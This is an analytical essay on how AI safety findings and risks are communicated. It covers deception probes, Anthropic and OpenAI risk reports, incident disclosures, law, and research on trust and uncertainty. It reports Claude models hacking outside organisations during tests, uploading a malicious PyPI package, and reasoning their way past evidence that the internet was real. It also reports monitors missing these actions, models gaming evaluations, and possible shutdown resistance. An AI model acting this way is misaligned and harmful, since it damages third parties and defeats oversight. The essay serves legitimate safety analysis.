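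A company that adopted the code alone would take on these burdens and invite attacks on its own claims, while its competitors did neither. Navaie expects the company would then struggle to compete for funding, staff and customers, and so doesn't rely on companies to adopt the code voluntarily. The prediction isn't based on data, but the incentive is easy to see.

The proposal is to make everyone follow the rules at once. Conferences could reject safety papers that don't comply. Funders could reserve 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims, and regulators and large buyers could ask for the same evidence. To discourage box-ticking, Navaie proposes that conferences and funders check some work at random. If they checked 5% of papers and always spotted an empty promise, a lab with ten such papers would have a 40% chance of being caught at least once.

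Conferences and funders have the least power over the companies with the most advanced models. Anthropic publishes interpretability research on its own website, where no conference can reject it, and companies that pay for their own research don't need grants. Regulators could make these companies follow the code, but Navaie thinks regulation is too slow to come first. The code would probably change academic papers before it changed the claims that matter most for deciding whether to release a model.

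It also isn't clear that higher-scoring papers would be more reliable. Navaie acknowledges this and plans to test whether they replicate better. The principles would also miss some familiar mistakes. A paper can score 2 for proportionate claims by using clear comparisons, even if it leaves out a simple method that would have outperformed its own.

### Smaller habits

Other practices take much less effort, and each addresses one kind of mistake. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) gives an example of a useful comparison. The researchers trained a probe on one model's role-played lies, then tried to make it work on other kinds of deception. For sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), their method raised the AUC from .606 to .662. They also reported that the best selection they could find with hindsight would have reached .832, so readers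 can see that the method closed only about a quarter of the gap. On another test, the ordinary probe already scored .874, and they called their own result uninformative.

Researchers also need somewhere to publish negative results. BlackboxNLP (2026), a workshop on interpreting language models, runs a reproducibility challenge for them because critical findings are often too narrow for an ordinary paper. Its *Call for Papers* offers a track for repeating established results in six pages or fewer, and encourages random baselines, effect sizes and tests on new models. A random baseline is the kind of control that showed how well SAE labels could score on networks that had learned nothing.

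Even a published correction may not reach people who read the original paper. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose a public platform where anyone can attach replications, failed attempts and criticisms to a claim at any time. Much of this material is scattered over forums and chat servers, some of which may disappear. Such a platform might have helped with the SQuAD citations, since a researcher who looked up the 2017 failures would have found the 2019 scores next to them. Lan and colleagues admit that it would need many active users, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The same risk applies to Navaie's scores.

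The easiest habit is to label unfinished work, as Anthropic does in its circuits updates. One update, from September 2025, shows that informal work can still include a proper check. Researchers had noticed that a text and its translation activated more of the same components inside a model as the text got longer. They suspected the model was building a fuller understanding of the text, but longer texts might just have accumulated meaningless overlaps. So they compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. These sentences were about equally long on average, but the last ones overlapped more between the two languages. When the researchers paired unrelated sentences instead, the last ones overlapped less, which also fits a fuller understanding.

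People often leave out such labels when they post about someone else's work, as happened with Cammarata's essay, so researchers should also state the main limit in the sentence people are most likely to quote.

### One probe result, stated three ways

Suppose a team trains a probe on role-played lies from one open model. The probe has an AUC of .98 on new role-plays but .70 on other kinds of deception. When the team sets it to flag 1% of honest answers, it catches 20 of 400 deceptive ones (5%) from those other kinds. These numbers are invented but realistic. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five probes had AUCs of .57 to .72 on unfamiliar deception and caught 2–8% of it at the same false alarm rate.

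An enthusiastic member of the team might write:

> Language models encode deception, and our probe detects it with 98% accuracy.

A disappointed colleague might write:

> Probes can't detect deception. They miss 95% of lies.

The first statement uses the score from the easy test and presents an AUC as accuracy. It also says "encode", which many readers will take to mean that the model uses this information when it lies. The second generalizes from one probe to all probes, and omits that the 95% depends on allowing very few false alarms. Other probes may do better. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general probe improved the AUC by only .032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by .108.

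Both could agree on this instead:

> We trained one probe on role-played lies from one open model. On new role-plays, it ranked a deceptive answer above an honest one 98% of the time. On other kinds of deception, it did so 70% of the time (95% interval 66–74%), where guessing would give 50%. When we set it to flag 1% of honest answers, it caught 20 of 400 deceptive ones (5%, interval 3–8%). A language model that only read the answers ranked them correctly 69% of the time, so we can't tell whether the probe is any better than that model. We did not select test examples that the probe was likely to get wrong. We have not tested whether the model uses the information we detected, or tried larger models, more varied training examples or models trained to evade the probe. Nobody should rely on this probe alone to monitor a model. We would reconsider if a new version caught most of the deceptive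 answers in a test by another team.

The warning about monitoring follows from the numbers. If 100 out of 10,000 answers were deceptive, the probe would flag about 104 answers. Only 5 of those would be deceptive, and the probe would miss the other 95 deceptive answers.

Most people won't quote a whole paragraph, so the team also needs a short version for the abstract:

A probe trained on one model's role-played lies caught only 5% of other kinds of deception at a 1% false alarm rate, though it ranked answers better than chance.

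## What companies tell the public, governments and investors

Officials, investors and customers usually can't check a company's statement about the limits of its methods the way a reader can check an abstract against the rest of a paper, because the company holds most of the evidence. They depend on the company's wording, which can differ between audiences.

### The "black box" claim

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to the US president, and later to the UK Parliament, about AI. People who wanted safety rules often called AI a "black box" because nobody could follow the logic behind its answers. The firm replied that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", but didn't name the advancements. It said that resolving the issue ensured the integrity of open-source models.

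*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, describes the responses to the statement. Neel Nanda answered that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had told a US Senate forum the same thing as the statement, but admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. The signatories included Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, and the programmer John Carmack, who said that he hadn't proofread the statement and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue".

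Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. People who follow AI debates could hear the retraction, but the officials who received the claim may never have heard it. The exaggeration also mattered to the firm's argument, because the firm could not have answered the people who wanted rules by saying only that interpretability researchers had made real progress by 2023, which was true.

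The same web page errs towards false precision in the other direction. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be. They also write that researchers have less than a thousandth of the understanding that engineers had of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. They admit they didn't calculate this figure, but write that "we stand by it anyway". This is honest, but it is hard to think of a finding that would change the number.

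Dario Amodei told the public in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". An essay in Tech Policy Press agrees that this is true of networks' inner workings, but objects that people in the industry pretend to know less than they do. For example, they know that a model responds to text by generating similar text, which the essay uses to explain some of the unethical behaviour in tests. By calling its model a black box, a company could excuse behaviour it should have predicted.

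### How developers describe their own models

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues for a rating of how much danger its models pose. The first came from Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. (The lead author is the same Bowman who warned against underclaiming.)

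In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the company's 186-page report, describes two other changes. Anthropic retroactively raised a risk rating for chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing that a gap in one of its safeguards had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It also sounded less sure of its "low" rating for automated research, because its models now score too high on the best tests for the results to be very informative.

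Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through Anthropic's argument claim by claim. Anthropic first claims that its models probably can't do much in secret, because they are bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising their actions. It then argues that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, because somebody would have noticed it. Anthropic is less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Finally, it expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most of the harm. These claims would support a risk rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it was less certain than before.

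This is a sensible adjustment, and it can matter more than the rest of the argument. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% if the argument is sound and 5% if it isn't, and that there is a 10% chance that it isn't. The total is then

$$0.9 \times 0.01\% + 0.1 \times 5\% \approx 0.51\%$$

Almost all of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so readers should look for where Anthropic says it could be mistaken. Anthropic says it is somewhat concerned that its models can do more in secret than it thinks, and it says many of its other claims would fail if that were true.

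Anthropic also claims that evaluation awareness only partially undermines its alignment assessment. Zvi thinks it could undermine the assessment quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerous. His objection is right, because Anthropic's claim could be true of most models but false of the dangerous ones that the assessment is supposed to rule out.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Two days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "no one fully understands the consequences" of such capable AI (VandeHei and Allen, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The two statements don't conflict, because the first only compares the model with others, and the most aligned model in the world can still be badly aligned. According to Mother Jones, an OpenAI official who prepares for self-improving AI said that the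 company's latest release brought "an important decrease in monitorability", meaning that it would be harder for researchers to understand the model's reasoning and predict its behaviour. That makes any claim about its alignment harder to check. OpenAI is more careful in its technical writing, where it warned that some models game evaluations.

Google DeepMind made a different argument for safety in 2025. Phuong and colleagues tested whether its models could scheme, which means covertly pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. They measured how well the models could evade oversight and how well they understood their own situation, and argued that a model that fails such tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. This argument doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals, but it holds only while the model fails the tests, and only if it was trying to pass.

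### What outside reviewers disputed

A member of Barrett's team led an outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case in April 2026. In a later paper, Barrett and colleagues tried to use the case on behalf of an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. They concluded that customers need safety cases for the underlying models to build their own, and that developers don't currently supply them. They also worry that companies can now produce safety documents so quickly, and with so much AI help, that a coherent document no longer proves anybody understands the system.

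METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigates their risks, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic gave it an unredacted version of the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but criticized the strength of its reasoning in several places. METR praised the presentation of the evidence again in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a version from March.

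METR was harsher about Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR also published a second version of the review, which accounted for the revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public report but kept the negative verdict.

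When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, according to thezvi, it questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic or a critic could truthfully announce only the finding that suited them. An official needs both, because the low risk finding applies to today's models, while the problems with the methodology affect whether the next "low" rating can be trusted.

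Companies also correct themselves. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview and three days later added a list of changes at the front, where readers would see it first. Two of the changes narrowed claims. Anthropic clarified that the document covered only risks from failures like those it had found in that model, whereas the earlier wording could have covered all future alignment risks. It also clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system rather than the whole system. Andreessen Horowitz could have corrected what it told the UK Parliament in the same way.

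Reviewers cannot always check all the evidence themselves. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, there was so much evidence that it had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", as VandeHei and Allen reported. Outside reviews may also not be requested. The trust that helps govern Anthropic may ask for one of the company's risk reports, but had not done so when Zvi read the August report. That report did include a review by Claude, which raised a concern Anthropic had dismissed, that developers who know what they will measure may end up training for it.

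### Several accounts of the same hacks

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

In its first public account, on 30 July, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the contractor that had built the tests. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Discloses Hacking Incidents Amid Alarm Over OpenAI Autonomous Cyberattacks* quoted Anthropic's explanation that Claude had acted on a "false belief" that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor security and two alignment problems, which it called motivated reasoning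 and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task.

In a letter to Congress, Anthropic gave a more reassuring explanation, calling the hacks "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, drew attention to the letter. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it and two other items on Calvin's list better, but defended the company's overall record.

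Anthropic published an assessment on 9 September that shows why its original, reassuring account was wrong. It had concluded that Claude mistook the internet for a simulation, based on Claude repeatedly writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic's researchers then reran the model from various points in the transcript, changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when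 the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system.

The researchers concluded that the model had reasoned its way towards the answer that let it continue. They also reported that the model's internal activity "weakly" suggested a mismatch between what it wrote and its internal state. This is a good use of an interpretability result, because they told readers how strong the evidence was and their main conclusion didn't depend on it.

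The letter's sentence about "misaligned goals" is still partly defensible. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had pursued any goal except finishing its task, or that it had tried to hide what it did. But Anthropic's August risk report had defined misalignment more broadly, as processing that could influence what a model does and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find clearly objectionable. A model can meet that definition without having a goal of its own. Many readers would have taken the letter to deny every kind of misalignment, though it denied only the most alarming kind.

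Representative Greg Casar and other lawmakers sent Anthropic questions on 10 August, and it replied on 24 August. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because Anthropic had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. One of the questions was whether the company could now confirm that there had been only three incidents. It could not truthfully have confirmed this, because there had been a fourth. Anthropic disclosed that incident a week after Casar's complaint, having found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

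Anthropic had also assured Congress that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could check this. Anthropic's September tests suggest that the assurance was right for one safeguard and too strong for another. The filters that block cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three hacks. The filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the hacks, but would have blocked only 7% of the actions in the third. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

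Anthropic reported an improvement in its newer models but cautioned readers about the result. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was fake, so Anthropic can't tell how much of Opus 5's 31% would carry over to the real internet.

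In October Anthropic disclosed further incidents, some involving government websites. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that in one incident a Claude model gave a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The White House called them "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both could be correct, because Anthropic was describing the damage and the White House was describing the conduct.

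### The prospectus

In the same month, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company gives the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the full filing is 335 pages long. Wang and Soni of Reuters had reviewed a draft in which risk factors took up roughly 80 of the 261 main pages, or 31%. For SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, the share was 14%.

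The page count is a poor measure of candour, though, because the 93 pages also cover staff turnover, data centres and dependence on a few large customers, according to an Associated Press story on KSAT. Anthropic's description of its tests is more informative. It told investors in the draft that models' potential awareness of evaluations "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Other readers received different wording. The last row of this table comes from a post by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment stress-testing lead, that VandeHei and Allen quoted.

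| Readers | What they learned about Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|
| Investors | Test awareness is a "significant limitation" |
| Readers of the August risk report | Test awareness undermines the alignment assessment only partially |
| Readers of the September assessment | Audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and nobody yet knows how to build tests that represent real use |
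| Hubinger's followers | Alignment auditing is "starting to get really hard" |

These statements can all be true, because a limitation can be both significant and partial. But an investor who saw only the first row would trust the tests less than someone who saw only the second. The rows don't show how much less often a test catches a misaligned model when the model recognises that it is being tested.

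In June 2026, before the filing, a columnist at Lawfare wrote that Anthropic "needs to shut up about how dangerous its models are", because governments don't like to hear that a product will cause mass unemployment and a wave of cyberattacks. After the filing, David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that the AI's abilities could outpace safety. Hsu objected to what Anthropic is doing, so a shorter list of risks would not have answered him. An investment strategist in the Associated Press story praised the filing's transparency, which he saw as a strength of US capital markets.

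Zvi thought the same filing played the danger down "quite a lot". He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary business problem. A sentence that the Associated Press quoted fits this description. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if they "were misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate" with great autonomy. Every verb after "if" describes something people do to an AI system. This draws attention away from the possibility that a system causes a catastrophe without anyone misusing it, though the sentence doesn't rule that out.

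Anthropic was more direct elsewhere in the filing, warning that models might resist being shut down or resort to something like blackmail to stay in operation. It also doubted that the insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Investors learned a lot about what *could* happen, but "could" covers everything from one chance in a million to near certainty, so a reader can find the same pages alarming or evasive.

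Zvi also thought that Anthropic had understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company would have little reason to hide this from the public, but many investors would prefer not to hear it.

### What the staff said

Several people who had worked on these systems spoke more plainly that autumn. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mother Jones reported that Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, largely agreed and wrote that its staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Wang and Soni reported that he put the probability of AI killing humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Amodei has given a 25% chance that AI development goes "very, very badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction.

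A company rating of "low" may not contradict these figures. Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers of the pilot risk report, which concluded that the risk was very low. Hubinger can believe both that conclusion and his own estimate, because the risk reports cover models that already exist, while his estimate covers a decade of future systems, including those of other companies. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be about 1% a year, and somebody who expects most of the danger to come from later systems would put this year's share far lower.

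A company that calls a risk "low" should say in the same sentence which models and which period it means, because most people would not know otherwise. Staff who give a probability of extinction should do the same. Otherwise, an official who hears a 10% estimate may think it applies to today's chatbots.

David Robinson, who has left OpenAI, led the team that explained the company's models and their possible risks to the public, according to Talking Points Memo. He joined in 2023 as a sceptic about both AI hype and AI doom. After three years he could no longer be sure that the arguments about catastrophe were wrong, and he called for regulation like that of nuclear power or aviation. His claim is weaker than Coxon's, but his job required him to know what was in the documents and what the engineers knew.

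The writer at Talking Points Memo supports regulation but objects to saying that an AI has "gone rogue". He thinks developers don't know what they have trained a model to do, so the phrase is like saying that paint went rogue because somebody used the wrong kind. On this view, Anthropic's debate about whether Claude had misaligned goals was partly irrelevant. The company could have told Congress that the model had done something dangerous that nobody had predicted, without settling that debate.

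Resignation letters are a biased sample, because the press doesn't cover people who leave quietly. People who stay may own shares, which could make them more optimistic or at least quieter. Hubinger's statement is harder to discount on these grounds, because he criticised the situation while still working for the company.

### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also tell the truth about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

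The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. It also sets a high threshold for a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law therefore probably wouldn't cover the sentence about "misaligned goals", because Claude's hacks did far less harm and Anthropic could argue that it was still investigating. Among other things, Calvin criticized a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would override significant parts of state law. In his response, Amodei cited the company's support for SB 53 as one of the sacrifices it had made for safety.

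The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, requires more detail. Developers must send the EU's AI Office a report on any model that could pose systemic risks. They have to justify accepting those risks, describe their safety margins, and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The last requirement comes close to making developers say what would change their minds. However, the public may see only a summary of the report.

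US securities law is stricter about omissions. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration document contains an important false statement or leaves out a fact that readers need to avoid being misled. The company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful, and the legal protection Congress gave to companies' forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings.

Securities law protects investors from losing money, and they can't lose more than they paid for their shares, so a bankruptcy and the end of humanity are the same size of loss. The State of AI describes the dilemma this creates for Anthropic. If the company describes the danger as its own staff do, any plaintiff's lawyer can quote the filing. If it describes something milder, a current employee is publicly contradicting the company.

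The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Its power to act against deception works best on claims that people can check. A company that advertises that its filter blocks 99% of attacks needs data to support the claim, but advertising the "most aligned" model carries less risk because lawyers can defend a vague superlative as ordinary salesmanship.

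Liability tends to lead companies to list many possible harms rather than estimate how likely they are. Leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit, while adding one more "could" has almost no downside. A probability such as Hubinger's 10% is easy to quote in court and hard to defend, so lawyers have good reason to remove it.

The law does more to make companies disclose past events. US courts have ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened, as a federal appeals court did in 2021 over a data leak at Google. A filing that warned only that Claude "could" break into other people's systems would have the same problem. In October 2026, US officials also began requiring AI companies to notify organisations affected by their models' security incidents. Neither rule would make a company publish the detection rate of its alignment tests.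 A regulator who wants that rate will have to ask for it specifically, as the EU does for safety margins in its code.

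## How uncertainty affects trust in experiments on audiences

A company might fear that nobody would trust it if it published the detection rate of its alignment tests and admitted that the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. Researchers have the same fear about admitting that a method is unreliable. Psychologists have tested fears like this on tens of thousands of people, although mostly with statistics on subjects such as unemployment and disease.

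### Ranges and vague hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). A third group read that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report it came from.

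The range did little or no harm to trust, while the vague statement clearly reduced trust in the number and slightly reduced trust in the writers. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement. Average trust in the writers, in the same order, was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19.

Here are the results from all four experiments combined. The figures are effect sizes ($d$), which means the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings:

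| What readers saw besides the number | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A vague statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

An effect size can be converted into a probability comparable to a probe's AUC. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.55 means there is about a 65% chance that a random person who saw only the number would trust it more than one who also saw the vague statement. For −0.15, the chance is 54%, where 50% would mean no difference.

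The vague statement probably reduced trust more than the range did because readers had to guess how wrong the number might be. The range in the first experiment was only about 5% either way, but people who read "somewhat higher or lower" rated the number as much more uncertain than people who saw the range did, and thought worse of it than the evidence justified. A researcher who says "our monitor is imperfect" may therefore cause listeners to underrate it, even though the sentence is true. Listeners can judge the monitor better if the researcher reports how many planted saboteurs it caught and gives a range for its detection rate.

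Small changes in wording also affected trust. In the third experiment, calling a figure "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers didn't notice that the word expressed uncertainty. Giving a range alone or writing "±99,000" after the estimate significantly reduced trust in the number, but giving a range next to the best estimate did not. The fourth experiment used immigration figures because people argue about immigration more than about unemployment. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less overall, but reacted to the uncertainty much as others did.

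In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the width of the range around a number for some readers and doubled it for others, but this made no significant difference to how uncertain readers thought the number was. Detection rates of 55–65% and 20–90% support very different decisions, but people without a technical background might react to them similarly unless somebody explains what the difference means.

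The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment answered a few questions. Some had seen a rate of 3.9%, some "an estimated 3.9%", and some the estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but had no significant effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. The test didn't include the vague statement, so it supports only the finding about ranges. The readers had also volunteered to answer and already trusted the statisticians a good deal.

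A much larger experiment gave similar results outside the UK. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others saw a vague statement that the figure was uncertain. On a 7-point scale, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points and the vague statement by 0.26.

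The effect of the range on trust in the source was −0.06 points (95% interval −0.12 to +0.01), which was not statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a small loss of trust, but probably one of no more than about 0.12 points. The vague statement reduced trust in the source by 0.12 points.

Claims about AI risk are often forecasts, and people might be more or less forgiving of uncertainty in a forecast than in a figure about the past. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, Kerr and colleagues found that people trusted the number of COVID-19 deaths in the past week about as much as the number expected in the next week. The vague statement again lowered trust in the number, but the range did not. Neither affected trust in the source.

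Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in any of these experiments, so researchers who expect candour to earn them trust may be disappointed. Other researchers have sometimes found an increase, for example with earthquake and climate projections. The evidence on ranges is also mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range reported less trust in scientists in general than people who saw a single number.

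People can also react to the same range in opposite ways. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, reviewed older studies of environmental risks in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite. A researcher who gives a range will probably lose the trust of a few listeners even if average trust stays the same.

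### When experts disagree

The 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes research on how people judge expert claims about a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. People tended to find the sources less credible when half the experts asserted a link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. The accurate conclusion in both cases is that nobody knows, but disagreement also suggests that some of the experts are incompetent or dishonest.

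Trust may also depend on who mentions the uncertainty. In one experiment with news stories about cancer research, readers trusted scientists and journalists more when the researchers themselves described the limits of their work than when outside scientists did. But a related experiment found that trust in the medical profession rose when outsiders raised the doubts. The review calls the findings on trust mixed, and neither result is a sound basis for a communication strategy.

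Alignment researchers often disagree in public about the odds of catastrophe and whether neurons can be interpreted. If the aluminium result applies to them, these disputes could reduce trust in the field more than any single researcher's caveats. Hiding the disputes would be misleading. Researchers could instead state jointly what they all agree is unknown, then explain where and why they disagree. For example, Nanda and Gao could both sign a statement that no existing technique fully explains a large model, although they draw different conclusions about what to work on.

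### Trust and support can move in opposite directions

Ranges are only one part of an honest message. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive texts based on official British material with balanced versions. The balanced versions covered benefits and risks, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings.

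In the experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, 1,959 unvaccinated people read either the persuasive or the balanced text. The two groups trusted what they read about equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. In the experiment on a new nuclear power station, 1,034 people read one of the two versions, and those who read the balanced one trusted both the text ($d$ = 0.17) and its producers ($d$ = 0.20) slightly more.

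The balanced texts did best among people who were already sceptical, who trusted the balanced text and its producers more than the persuasive ones and reported arguing against it less in their minds. Only the keenest supporters of vaccines, about 14% of that sample, found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy. Safety researchers who want to convince people who distrust AI companies should therefore be especially careful not to sound promotional.

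The persuasive text about nuclear power won more support for building the plant, even though people trusted it less. The experiment had no control group that read nothing, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the persuasive text had raised support or the balanced one had lowered it. Either way, someone who measures success by support will sometimes prefer the message people trust less. Losing support is a more realistic worry about candour than a collapse of trust. An official could believe everything an honest researcher says about interpretability and support it less as a result.

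The experiment can't show which part of the balanced text mattered, because the researchers changed several things at once. They also didn't name a source, so readers couldn't consider its reputation or commercial interests.

### The climate panel's words for probability

Climate scientists faced the problem of describing uncertainty to governments long before alignment researchers did. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a fixed vocabulary. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out these terms for likelihood:

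| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high, expresses confidence in a finding. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. This lets them distinguish a 50% probability based on excellent data from one that is mostly guesswork.

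Readers don't always interpret probability words as writers intend. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, showed people in 24 countries sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the sentences conveyed. In every sample, people gave answers closer to 50% than the probabilities the panel intended. In earlier work that the 2019 review describes, the typical reader took "very likely" to mean about 65–75%, although the panel meant at least 90%.

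Printing numbers next to the IPCC's uncertainty terms helped readers understand them. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of people read the terms as the panel intended. This rose to 40% when they saw the numerical ranges, so most readings were still wrong. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, recommended that the panel always print a range with the words and change its definitions to fit ordinary usage. Authors who were sure enough could then narrow the range, for instance from "likely (60–85%)" to "likely (65–75%)".

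Different fields use the same words for different probabilities. US intelligence guidelines, which Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested on 924 people in *Verbal probabilities*, define "very unlikely" as 5–20%. An intelligence analyst would therefore call a 15% chance "very unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it "unlikely". In studies of health risks, people put "very likely" at 84% on average, according to the review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC reports, notes complaints that even trained authors had applied the vocabulary inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear.

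AI researchers could copy the practice of stating a probability and the quality of the evidence separately. In the earlier worked example, the probability that a model was hiding bad goals after a clean test was between 1.2% and 8.6%. A report could call this "very unlikely (1–9%)" and add that confidence is low, because nobody knows how well planted problems represent natural ones.

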